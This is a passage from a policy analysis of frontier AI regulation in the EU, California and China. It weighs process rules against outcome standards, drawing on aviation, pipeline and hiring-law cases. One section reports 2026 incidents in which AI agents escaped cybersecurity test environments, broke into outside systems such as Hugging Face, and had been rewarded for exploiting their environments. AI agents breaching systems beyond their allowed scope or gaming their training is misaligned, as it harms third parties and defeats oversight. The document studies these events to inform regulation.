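The state laws already go part of the way towards regulating firms. Most of their duties depend on the developer's revenue as well as its compute, and some cover how it uses models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a hybrid a sensible intermediate step. Revenue is a poorer choice than spending because a well-funded laboratory with no sales yet could train an extremely capable model and have very few duties under these laws. The FRONTIER Act would use both revenue and AI spending to identify its largest developers, but it requires a firm to meet both conditions,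 so it would also miss such a laboratory.

A dangerous model from a small firm is a harder problem. Michigan's bill uses lower limits meant to reach cheaper models. It would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million across their models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks this was aimed at developers like DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million, although the work leading up to it seems to have cost much more. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the largest companies. Spending would then be as poor a guide as compute, and regulators would have to test models to find the dangerous ones.

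## Is weak measurement the reason regulators chose process rules?

The EU, US states and China wrote very different rules, although they had much the same evaluation methods. The table compares what the rules require. California's row is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an official summary of the bill from shortly before it passed. New York and Illinois impose duties similar to California's.

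| Rule | What it demands | Pass mark | Who sets it | Could current evaluations certify that a model meets it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, frontier models | Assess and reduce systemic risk, and justify the remaining risk as acceptable | None in law; developers define their own risk tiers | The developer, within the Code's conditions | Rarely; tests can show that a model has reached a tier, but only provisionally that it has not |
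| EU, high-risk systems | "An appropriate level of accuracy" | No number | The developer, guided by technical standards | Yes, for common errors in a defined use, once somebody chooses a number |
| California, frontier models | Adopt and publish protocols against catastrophic harm, and report incidents | None | The developer, if its framework contains one | Not for the risk itself, though an inspector can check whether the developer followed its protocols |
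| China, public generative AI services | Pass tests of answers and training data | At least 90% acceptable answers, among others | The state's standards committee | Yes, for the questions used |
| China, weapons and loss of control | Follow recommendations | None | Nobody | No |

This is roughly what one would expect if weak measurement kept numbers out of the law, except that the EU set no figure for accuracy, which it could measure. But several other causes could have produced the same texts, so the drafters' stated reasons also matter.

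### What the drafters said about testing

The experts whom Newsom asked for advice in 2024 gave the clearest statement of the measurement problem. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote of "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". They noted that medical policy can often rest on randomised trials. For AI, they recommended using a wider range of evidence, including simulations and historical cases, and adopting policies that generate more of it. SB 53 draws directly on their work, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, so there is a documented link between immature evaluation and a law built on disclosure. However, Bommasani and colleagues did not argue that weak tests ruled out a limit on risk, and they took no position on any particular bill.

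The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers frontier models, treats gaps in the science as a reason for caution, but does not say that they are why it sets no risk limit. The experts who chaired the drafting also mention "challenging legal constraints". Those constraints alone could explain the missing limit, because a code on how to comply with Article 55 could hardly add one that the Act itself lacks.

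Newsom's main complaint in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill selected models by size and cost. This counts against the measurement argument, because a law based on "the system's actual risks" would need better evaluations than SB 1047 did. He also insisted that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", which resembles the measurement argument, but he never mentioned the bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, or any difficulty in enforcing it. In a statement from his own office, California Senate District 11, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

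Companies have made the argument from immature testing more directly. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling US senators that the science of testing and auditing AI "is in its infancy". They interpret this as a case for delaying regulation, but in the quoted passage he asks for research funding so that a testing regime will work. A joint industry statement published by EuroISPA (2025), an association of European internet providers, called for a simpler Code and described the relevant standards as "lacking or only beginning to emerge".

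People on several sides thought the science was immature, but none of them said that a legislature had removed a limit because no test could enforce it. Such a statement would be the best support for the hypothesis. The Commission came closest when it explained that it uses training compute because it could not feasibly list the abilities that make a model general-purpose. That explanation concerns which models the law covers, not how safe they must be.

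### Industry opposition and federal pressure

The strongest evidence for lobbying as an explanation is the removal of independent audits from SB 53. An Assembly committee added the audits in July 2025 despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Legislators then amended the bill so heavily that the committee had to hear it again on 11 September, as CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records. According to the California Assembly's analysis for that stage, legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The first change listed is the removal of the audits, which would have started in 2030.

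Weak measurement does not explain this well. The auditor had to check whether a company followed its own safety plan, which requires documents and interviews but no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues thought evaluation science was immature, but had still called outside risk assessment essential because developers alone could not fully understand the technology.

Other provisions that need no evaluation also became weaker. The maximum fine for a catastrophic incident fell from $10 million to $1 million, and companies gained the right to redact trade secrets from safety reports, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. SB 53 also left out the developer liability in SB 1047. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener ended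 a message announcing his amendments with the words "No liability". Immature testing before release is a weak reason to drop liability, because liability does not require predicting harm. Tracing a harm may still be difficult when one company builds a model, another adapts it and a customer misuses it.

The industry clearly had a stake in SB 1047 from the start. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to the bill. Newsom wrote near the start of his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and later warned against curtailing innovation. This does not prove that lobbying caused the veto.

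In Europe, the lobbying and the argument about measurement are hard to separate. The entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024) in Germany's public register of lobbyists, the Lobbyregister, lists two papers on the draft Code that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to the economics ministry in early 2025. In the April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked for outside assessment to be optional, partly because "AI evaluation science and standards are nascent" and qualified assessors are few. This was largely true, though Microsoft had a commercial interest in saying it. Its request in the same paper to drop near-miss reporting is harder to defend on scientific grounds, since a company can report a near miss without forecasting anything, and researchers need the data.

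Microsoft's February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, asks for "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive Measures". It objects, for instance, to a commitment to spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment. But Microsoft did not propose a maximum level of risk for models. It wanted freedom to choose its methods, which a loose process rule also provides, so the paper does not contradict the idea that companies prefer process rules.

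Meta was blunter, calling the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Its report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, concludes that large technology firms succeeded in weakening the Code. Kroet (2025) reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code of practice* that the industry still had "serious concerns" about the third draft. The final Code nevertheless requires outside evaluators, with exceptions, and keeps harmful manipulation among the four compulsory risks. Microsoft had wanted manipulation moved off that list, and the science supported one of its reasons, which was that manipulation is difficult to measure in a model not yet built into a product.

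Federal pressure is a weaker explanation for the state laws. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their own AI rules, which may have discouraged ambitious bills. But the Senate dropped that plan at the start of July, and California's committee endorsed the audits about two weeks later. Federal proposals also don't always favour process rules. The FRONTIER Act would override parts of the state laws and create its own outcome standard.

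### The variety of AI's uses

Regulators might sensibly choose process rules even if evaluations were excellent, because one model can do so many things. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare such a model to a Swiss army knife. In one of their examples, a restaurant uses a model to pass customers' orders to the kitchen. A regulator could set a maximum error rate for orders. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill somebody, and the error rate for orders does not measure that risk.

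An outcome standard covers only the problems a regulator has identified in advance, and users keep finding new uses for AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum conclude that the developer is better placed than the regulator to watch for new problems, and that the law should require it to do so continuously. They accept performance tests for narrow tasks, though. For example, they say an AI-assisted braking system should pass the same test as any other car's brakes.

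This explains the EU's accuracy rule well, because one article covers everything from recruitment software to medical devices. It explains the rules on catastrophic risk less well. A legislature can forbid a model from giving substantial help with biological weapons without listing the model's other uses, and the frontier laws already name the few catastrophes they cover.

Variety also has a different effect in Coglianese and Lazer's older scheme, where it counts against prescriptive rules but leaves outcome standards available as long as results are easy to measure. For weapons, variety is mainly a measurement problem, because a user could get the forbidden help in countless ways and testers cannot try them all. China applies the same content marks to every chatbot that needs to file, whatever people use it for, so a uniform test of a multi-purpose product is possible when the regulator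 cares about one kind of result and can recognise it.

### Practices companies already had

Legislators may also have required safety frameworks because companies had already written them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly committed to even the most burdensome measures under discussion, such as risk assessments. Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure would cost companies little because they already produce much of the information for their own use.

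Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, described SB 53 the same way. According to Bloomberg Law, she said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and will then have to publish and follow them. Wiener had complained after the veto that voluntary industry commitments "are not enforceable", and his new bill made some of them enforceable.

Copying the companies' frameworks explains the form of SB 53 well, but not the release bans that California and New York both passed while the same frameworks existed. It also leaves open why the companies chose this form. They may have preferred to keep control of their own limits, or they may have been no better than regulators at measuring the risk.

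### Disagreement about acceptable risk

Even if evaluators could measure a model's risk precisely, a legislature may find it easier to agree on the word "unreasonable" than on a numerical limit on risk, because voters disagree about how much is acceptable. Suppose evaluators proved that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that killed 1,000 people. The expected toll would be one death every ten years, far below that of many ordinary products. Some voters would accept this for a model that speeds up medical research, while others would reject any avoidable chance of mass death. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% felt "worried" about generative AI and 17% "pessimistic", while 27% felt "optimistic" and 11% "excited".

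This explanation has less direct testimony behind it than lobbying does. The chairs of the Code mention "difficult trade-offs" without describing them, and a vague word in a statute does not prove that the drafters disagreed about the number. The melanoma example is better evidence, because the EU has set no minimum there even though testers can count the errors.

### What each explanation predicts

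| Explanation | Prediction | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak measurement | Numerical limits appear only where tests are reliable, and duties that need no estimate of risk survive | China's content marks; the lack of a number for catastrophic risk anywhere | The EU's accuracy rule; the loss of California's audits and liability |
| Industry opposition | Costly duties shrink before a bill becomes law, whether or not they depend on tests | California's audits and fines; New York's amendments | Illinois' audits; manipulation in the EU Code |
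| Variety of uses | General models get process rules, and narrow uses get outcome standards | One vague accuracy rule for many EU products | China's uniform marks for chatbots |
| Copying companies | Laws require what leading developers already do | SB 53's safety frameworks | The release bans; China's tests |
| Disagreement about acceptable risk | Laws avoid numbers even where tests are good, unless one authority can settle the question | Melanoma detectors; China's content marks | The release bans, in part, since legislators did agree to forbid "unreasonable" risk |

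China's marks therefore fit two explanations, good measurement and a settled value judgement. Other cases help to separate the two. For melanoma software, measurement is good but the value judgement is unsettled, and there is no numerical limit. For help with biological weapons, nearly everybody agrees that the result is intolerable, but testers cannot rule it out, and none of the three jurisdictions has a numerical limit. Such a limit seems to need both reliable measurement and agreement about what to forbid. This is only a reasonable inference, because the cases are few and China differs from the EU and the US in many other ways.

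The order of events in California helps separate the effects of weak measurement from those of lobbying. Early drafts of SB 1047 already used phrases such as "reasonably exclude" and set no maximum probability of harm. Industry pressure could help remove the loose outcome standards that followed, but not a numerical limit the bill had never contained. Wiener might have left out a number because he expected resistance, though the bill he introduced met plenty of it anyway. Weak measurement more likely explains why nobody tried to put a number on catastrophic risk, while lobbying better explains why California ended up with smaller fines and no audits.

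### Whether waiting prevents the evidence from appearing

If regulators write weak rules because the evidence is weak, those rules may fail to produce better evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information.

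Their argument starts from the fact that developers hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Developers may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If companies follow this advice and legislators wait for proof of danger before requiring records, the proof may never exist.

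Bommasani and colleagues cite ExxonMobil as a historical parallel. Its researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain or speculative, and outsiders did not have its evidence.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would generate evidence, including model registration, risk assessments and incident reports, and compare seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. By their count, the EU had adopted nine fully and five partly, and China had adopted three fully and seven partly, counting one proposal. The US federal government had one in place, its AI Safety Institute, and had only proposed partial versions of two more. The state laws have since added several others, such as incident reporting.

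They also suspect that some calls for more evidence are meant to delay regulation, as they were in the debate over tobacco. They note that a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy did not list the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. Two of the five also worked on California's report, which still recommended outside assessment, so a call for better evidence is not necessarily lobbying.

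The case for disclosure is strongest for facts that a company only has to record, such as a break-in or a failed safeguard. It is weaker for evaluations, because people learn little about the risk from the published result of a poor test.

### When a company's own test defines compliance

Under a process rule, a developer may have little reason to improve its tests. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and the developer's framework requires $20 million of extra safeguards if a test finds it. The old test has a 40% chance of finding the ability, and a better one has an 80% chance. The developer complies with its framework whichever test it uses, but switching to the better one raises its expected spending on safeguards from $8 million to $16 million, plus the cost of building the test.

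Abdu and Jacobs contrast AI with other industries, where experts usually agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. AI companies design and promote their own evaluations before any such agreement exists, and policymakers come to treat these as standards. With little consensus on what makes a good evaluation, a company can choose the ones that suit it, including some that would make almost any new model look good. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected general ability. A developer could raise its score on such a benchmark by making the model more capable without making it safer.

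Several measures work against this, and none relies on a developer wanting to find problems with its own model. The EU's Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, and its recitals encourage developers to advance the methods. A signatory that kept using an outdated test would therefore have to defend it to the AI Office. The Office is also commissioning its own tests for biological threats. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster to support research and safety testing, if the legislature funds it.

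Courts could add a stronger incentive. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a defendant's safety documents with its competitors', so that a developer with unusually weak tests would look careless after an accident. None of the seven jurisdictions had adopted this as of February 2025.

Independent researchers could expose weak tests sooner, but developers' terms of service often forbid safety research on their models, as Bommasani and colleagues report. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work. Outsiders also need to know what developers did. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose, developers averaged 31% for information about how they reduce risks. The EU's AI Office now receives unredacted frameworks, so its staff can compare developers' methods.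 Researchers in California have only the published versions, from which companies may remove trade secrets.

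## Do process rules reduce harm?

Aviation regulators have for decades certified software whose failure rate nobody can measure. They rely on a process rule, and airliners are very safe. Process rules in other industries have had mixed results, depending largely on whether anyone measured the harm independently. The record of process rules for AI is short and so far looks more like the failures than the successes.

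### Aviation software

Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. The blogger leepike (2010) explains this figure as a budget. Suppose that all aircraft of one type will together fly 10 million hours, and that the design has ten subsystems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures. To expect no more than one catastrophe in the fleet's lifetime, the rate of each failure can be at most

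1 / (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Engineers can estimate a very small failure rate for mechanical parts by combining the measured failure rates of separate components. Software fails when it meets a situation that its designers handled wrongly, rather than from wear, and nobody knows how many such situations remain.

Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* bound, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident, which would take about 340 years even with a thousand machines running at once. Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write the same program, so that one version would still work if another failed. If two versions each failed independently once in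 100,000 hours, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts, and proving that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing as proving that the software meets the original target.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. Suppose that engineers start with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then run it for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours without one is

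*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. A program that has worked perfectly for ten years therefore has only an even chance of working perfectly for the next ten, unless the engineers have other reasons to trust it. Realistic testing can usually support a claim of one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 hours, which is at least 10,000 times worse than the target.

Certifiers therefore accept evidence about how a company made the software. The main standard, DO-178C, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Instead, the standard grades software by the worst effect a failure could have. For the most critical grade, a company must meet 71 objectives, and someone independent of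 the work must check 30 of them. The company must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test, and its tests must show that each condition in every decision can change that decision's result.

None of this proves a rate of one in a billion. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* quotes a British certifier who admitted that nobody could fully verify the Airbus A320's software, which regulators had certified anyway.

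The arrangement works partly because of what happens after certification. Manufacturers seldom change certified software, and they must analyse and re-verify each change. Independent bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigate crashes and publish the causes, and regulators can order every operator to fix a fault. Aircraft types also stay in service for decades. If a thousand aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate 3 million hours in that time, which is far short of a billion but enough to reveal many faults that testing missed.

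The process can still fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software met its specification, but Boeing had underestimated how dangerous this behaviour would be, so checking against the specification did not help. Investigators identified the cause, and US regulators grounded the fleet for 20 months.

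Frontier AI lacks most of these conditions. Popular models accumulate use much faster than aircraft do, but developers replace them within months, so a good service record soon applies to an old product. No body with the NTSB's powers investigates AI incidents. Developers train abilities into a model instead of specifying them as written requirements, so auditors can't trace requirements through code to tests as they can in aviation.

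### Toxic chemicals, chicken and gas pipelines

In the 1990s, 14 US states required manufacturing plants to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared how releases changed at just over 31,000 plants in these states and elsewhere. Comparing changes rather than levels removes fixed differences, such as one state having dirtier industries. Releases fell by about 30% more at plants under the planning laws, though the effect faded after about six years. These plants were also more likely to take measures that prevent pollution at its source.

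Some of these laws, including the one in Massachusetts, did not require plants to carry out their plans. Planning may still have helped because plants pay for the chemicals they waste, and a manager who has to record where those chemicals go may find a cheap way to use less. However, plants reported their own releases and had to do so only above a threshold. In a 2008 paper, Bennear estimated that plants that stopped reporting could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. The true effect of the planning laws may therefore be smaller than 30%.

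In a 1996 rule, the Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt hazard plans. Large plants had to have them by January 1998, small ones by January 1999 and very small ones by January 2000. Michael Williams and Eric Ebel (2012) combined surveys of chicken slaughterhouses with national illness records. The share of carcasses contaminated with salmonella fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000. They estimated that this fall prevented about 190,000 illnesses in 2000, with a range from 37,000 to 500,000. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in the industry could explain some of the fall.

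The regulation that imposed the planning duty also set a limit on salmonella. Officials took 51 samples from a chicken plant, and no more than 12 could test positive. The best result in this group therefore comes from a process rule combined with an outcome standard.

Gas pipelines are the clear case of process rules failing. Since 2004, US operators have had to run a written programme for pipelines near people to identify threats, choose suitable inspections and make repairs. In September 2010, a pipeline owned by the utility PG&E exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. PG&E had a programme, and regulators had audited it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that PG&E's records described the pipe as seamless, but it had a badly welded seam from 1956, so PG&E had chosen an inspection method that could not detect bad seams. In a 2015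 study of these programmes nationwide, the NTSB found that corrosion and material failures had stayed low, but it found no evidence that total incidents on the covered pipelines had fallen.

In the two successes, somebody measured the results, in pounds of chemicals or numbers of contaminated carcasses, so a plant whose plan achieved nothing would look bad. Plants also stood to gain from reducing waste or failing fewer inspections. At San Bruno, the auditors checked a programme based on false information, and operators have no continuous measure of how close a pipeline is to exploding. An AI developer's framework has the same weakness if its tests cannot detect the relevant ability.

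### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish a measurement without setting a pass mark. An employer that uses software to score or screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The main figure is the impact ratio:

*impact ratio* = *selection rate of a group* / *selection rate of the most selected group*

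If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but under the city's law an employer may publish a ratio of 0.75, or 0.4, and continue using the software. Federal law against discrimination still applies, so publishing a low ratio could lead to a lawsuit.

Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audits published by 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own software does so, without having to tell anyone if it decides it is exempt.

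The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

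The law failed because employers decided whether it applied to them and officials mostly waited for complaints. Immature evaluation science cannot explain the failure, because calculating an impact ratio takes only counting and division. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness in enforcement. Advocates at ARI point out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that it has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois will at least have annual audits from 2028.

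### What developers promise, and how it changes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's, for example, now covers manipulation and the internal use of models. But the institute, which campaigns on AI risk, judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to stop a release. Anthropic's framework received the highest grade, a B-.

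*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the most detailed study of how these documents change, tracks commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of the roughly 300 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. The revisions also added 173 new commitments. If these additions are counted as changes, the share that were weakened, removed or moved falls to just under half.

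Google DeepMind's threshold for AI speeding up AI research, for instance, originally gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The later version refers only to "historical rates", which gives an inspector much less to measure, although the announcement described the thresholds as sharper.

Developers often did not point out such changes. Zhu could not identify 64% of them from the developer's own account of the revision, or 30% if a vague reference to the general subject counts. The share was 70% for weakenings and 52% for strengthenings. SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification for a material change, but the share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect. Zhu used Claude models to classify the changes,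 and no second human checked the work, though other Claude models also found that most changes were weakenings.

Nobody has a comparable figure for broken commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, collects cases, and Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. xAI had set its own outcome standard and had a score to compare with it, so a lack of measurement was not the problem.

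OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not fully applied, and Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that the release broke California law. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that can also act independently over long periods. It also acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability. It is hard to show that a company broke a commitment when nobody can measure whether the commitment applied.

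Anthropic avoided some of this risk by writing two documents. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy contains the detailed commitments, while a thinner compliance framework is its official document under SB 53. According to Gallagher, the framework defines risk levels but ties no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety conditions. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but his account suggests that a strict self-imposed rule can distort the evaluations it depends on.

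These cases show how a developer can satisfy a law based on frameworks by reinterpreting or rewriting the framework. Because they come from a group that looks for violations, they cannot be used to estimate how common violations are.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Anthropic found that its models had reached other organisations' systems during tests. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

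OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. According to its technical report, as covered in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, staff saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The report also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

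*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a project with Microsoft funding, argues that governance duties assume a firm can foresee and control its risks, and that autonomous agents weaken both assumptions. The argument is persuasive for behaviour that nobody has seen before. At OpenAI, however, people had seen the behaviour weeks earlier, and the company failed to act on it. A process rule can address such a failure, for instance by requiring the company to stop a test when an agent escapes.

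No official inspection uncovered any of the incidents whose discovery is publicly known. Outside security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. The site had stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI says the agents used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. Reuters exposed another incident, involving a German website. Fischer and Presta add in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that Google told the public only when a newspaper asked, nearly two months after the event. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about a breach of a Medicare statistics site, then wrote to a general inbox, and later apologised.

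### What the companies had to report

California officials told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident depends mostly on harm that has already happened. According to the law firm DWT (2025), loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and so does harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Mission Local reports that the law also covers some dangerously deceptive behaviour by models, but only outside an evaluation.

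If an agent escapes and breaks into a company without hurting anyone, the event is a near miss in these terms. Near misses are the most useful early evidence about rare disasters, so under the law regulators receive the least information about the events they could learn the most from. The New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no incident so far has clearly met it.

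Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the break-in. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is probably right about reporting. The bill's reporting duty would also have been a process rule, but with a better trigger. It counted a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested as an incident, provided this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

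EU law reaches further, though how far is unclear. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but filed no formal report on RubyGems or the German website, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious damage, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. The Commission's guidance adds serious cybersecurity breaches but does not bind companies. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

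### The European Commission's response

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, soon after the break-in became public. It first sent many developers requests for information about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents themselves, asking among other things whether these had affected organisations in the EU. Fischer and Presta report that the Office had found OpenAI's original disclosure insufficient.

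On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a fine.

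A central legal question is whether the Act applies to a model that a company is still testing. The Act exempts research and regulates products that companies put on the market. The model with the largest role in the Hugging Face incident was one OpenAI used only internally. The Commission says the duties apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases, but other lawyers dispute this.

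Even if the Commission wins that argument, it can have a model withdrawn from the European market, but that does little about a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also reply that it has already shut the model down and moved to another. He suggests using the Code of Practice, which both companies signed, and clarifying which safeguards regulators can require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed the fault.

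### The case for giving the rules more time

Defenders of the new laws can fairly reply that it is too soon to judge them. SB 53 had been in force for about six months when agents broke into Hugging Face, and the AI Office could not yet impose fines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded in February that nobody could yet assess in detail how the new duties would affect companies' practices or actual harm. Bennear had years of data from thousands of plants, while the frontier laws cover a handful of companies.

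Disclosure has also made criticism possible. Zhu could count the changes only because developers publish their frameworks, and the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its promises because the company had published both the promises and a report on the model. The California Legislature gave disclosure as one purpose of SB 53, arguing that timely reports let the government respond as dangerous capabilities emerge.

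Outside pressure has changed some behaviour. After the break-in, OpenAI adopted an internal procedure for reporting such incidents faster and called for strengthening SB 53. In September it joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits.

This reply is convincing about frameworks but less convincing about incidents. Much of what the public knows about the break-ins came from journalists, outside researchers and investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, could examine only 18 days of activity at OpenAI and agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. The legal duties led to one known report to the AI Office and none that California's officials considered mandatory.

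To find out whether these laws reduce harm, researchers would need, besides more time, a count of escapes and near misses that all developers compile the same way before and after a duty takes effect. Bennear could use a national register of chemical releases that covered states with and without planning laws. AI has no such register, and one based on the present reporting thresholds would omit most of the 2026 incidents.

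## What would a workable outcome standard need?

An outcome standard for frontier AI would have to describe a result precisely enough that different people testing the same model reach the same verdict. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes this as the test of a usable limit. Many existing limits on AI fail it. For instance, "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon is a sensible concern but too vague to enforce consistently, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Proposed improvements range from capping the probability of a catastrophe to making somebody pay for one afterwards, and they require different measurements.

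### Numerical risk limits

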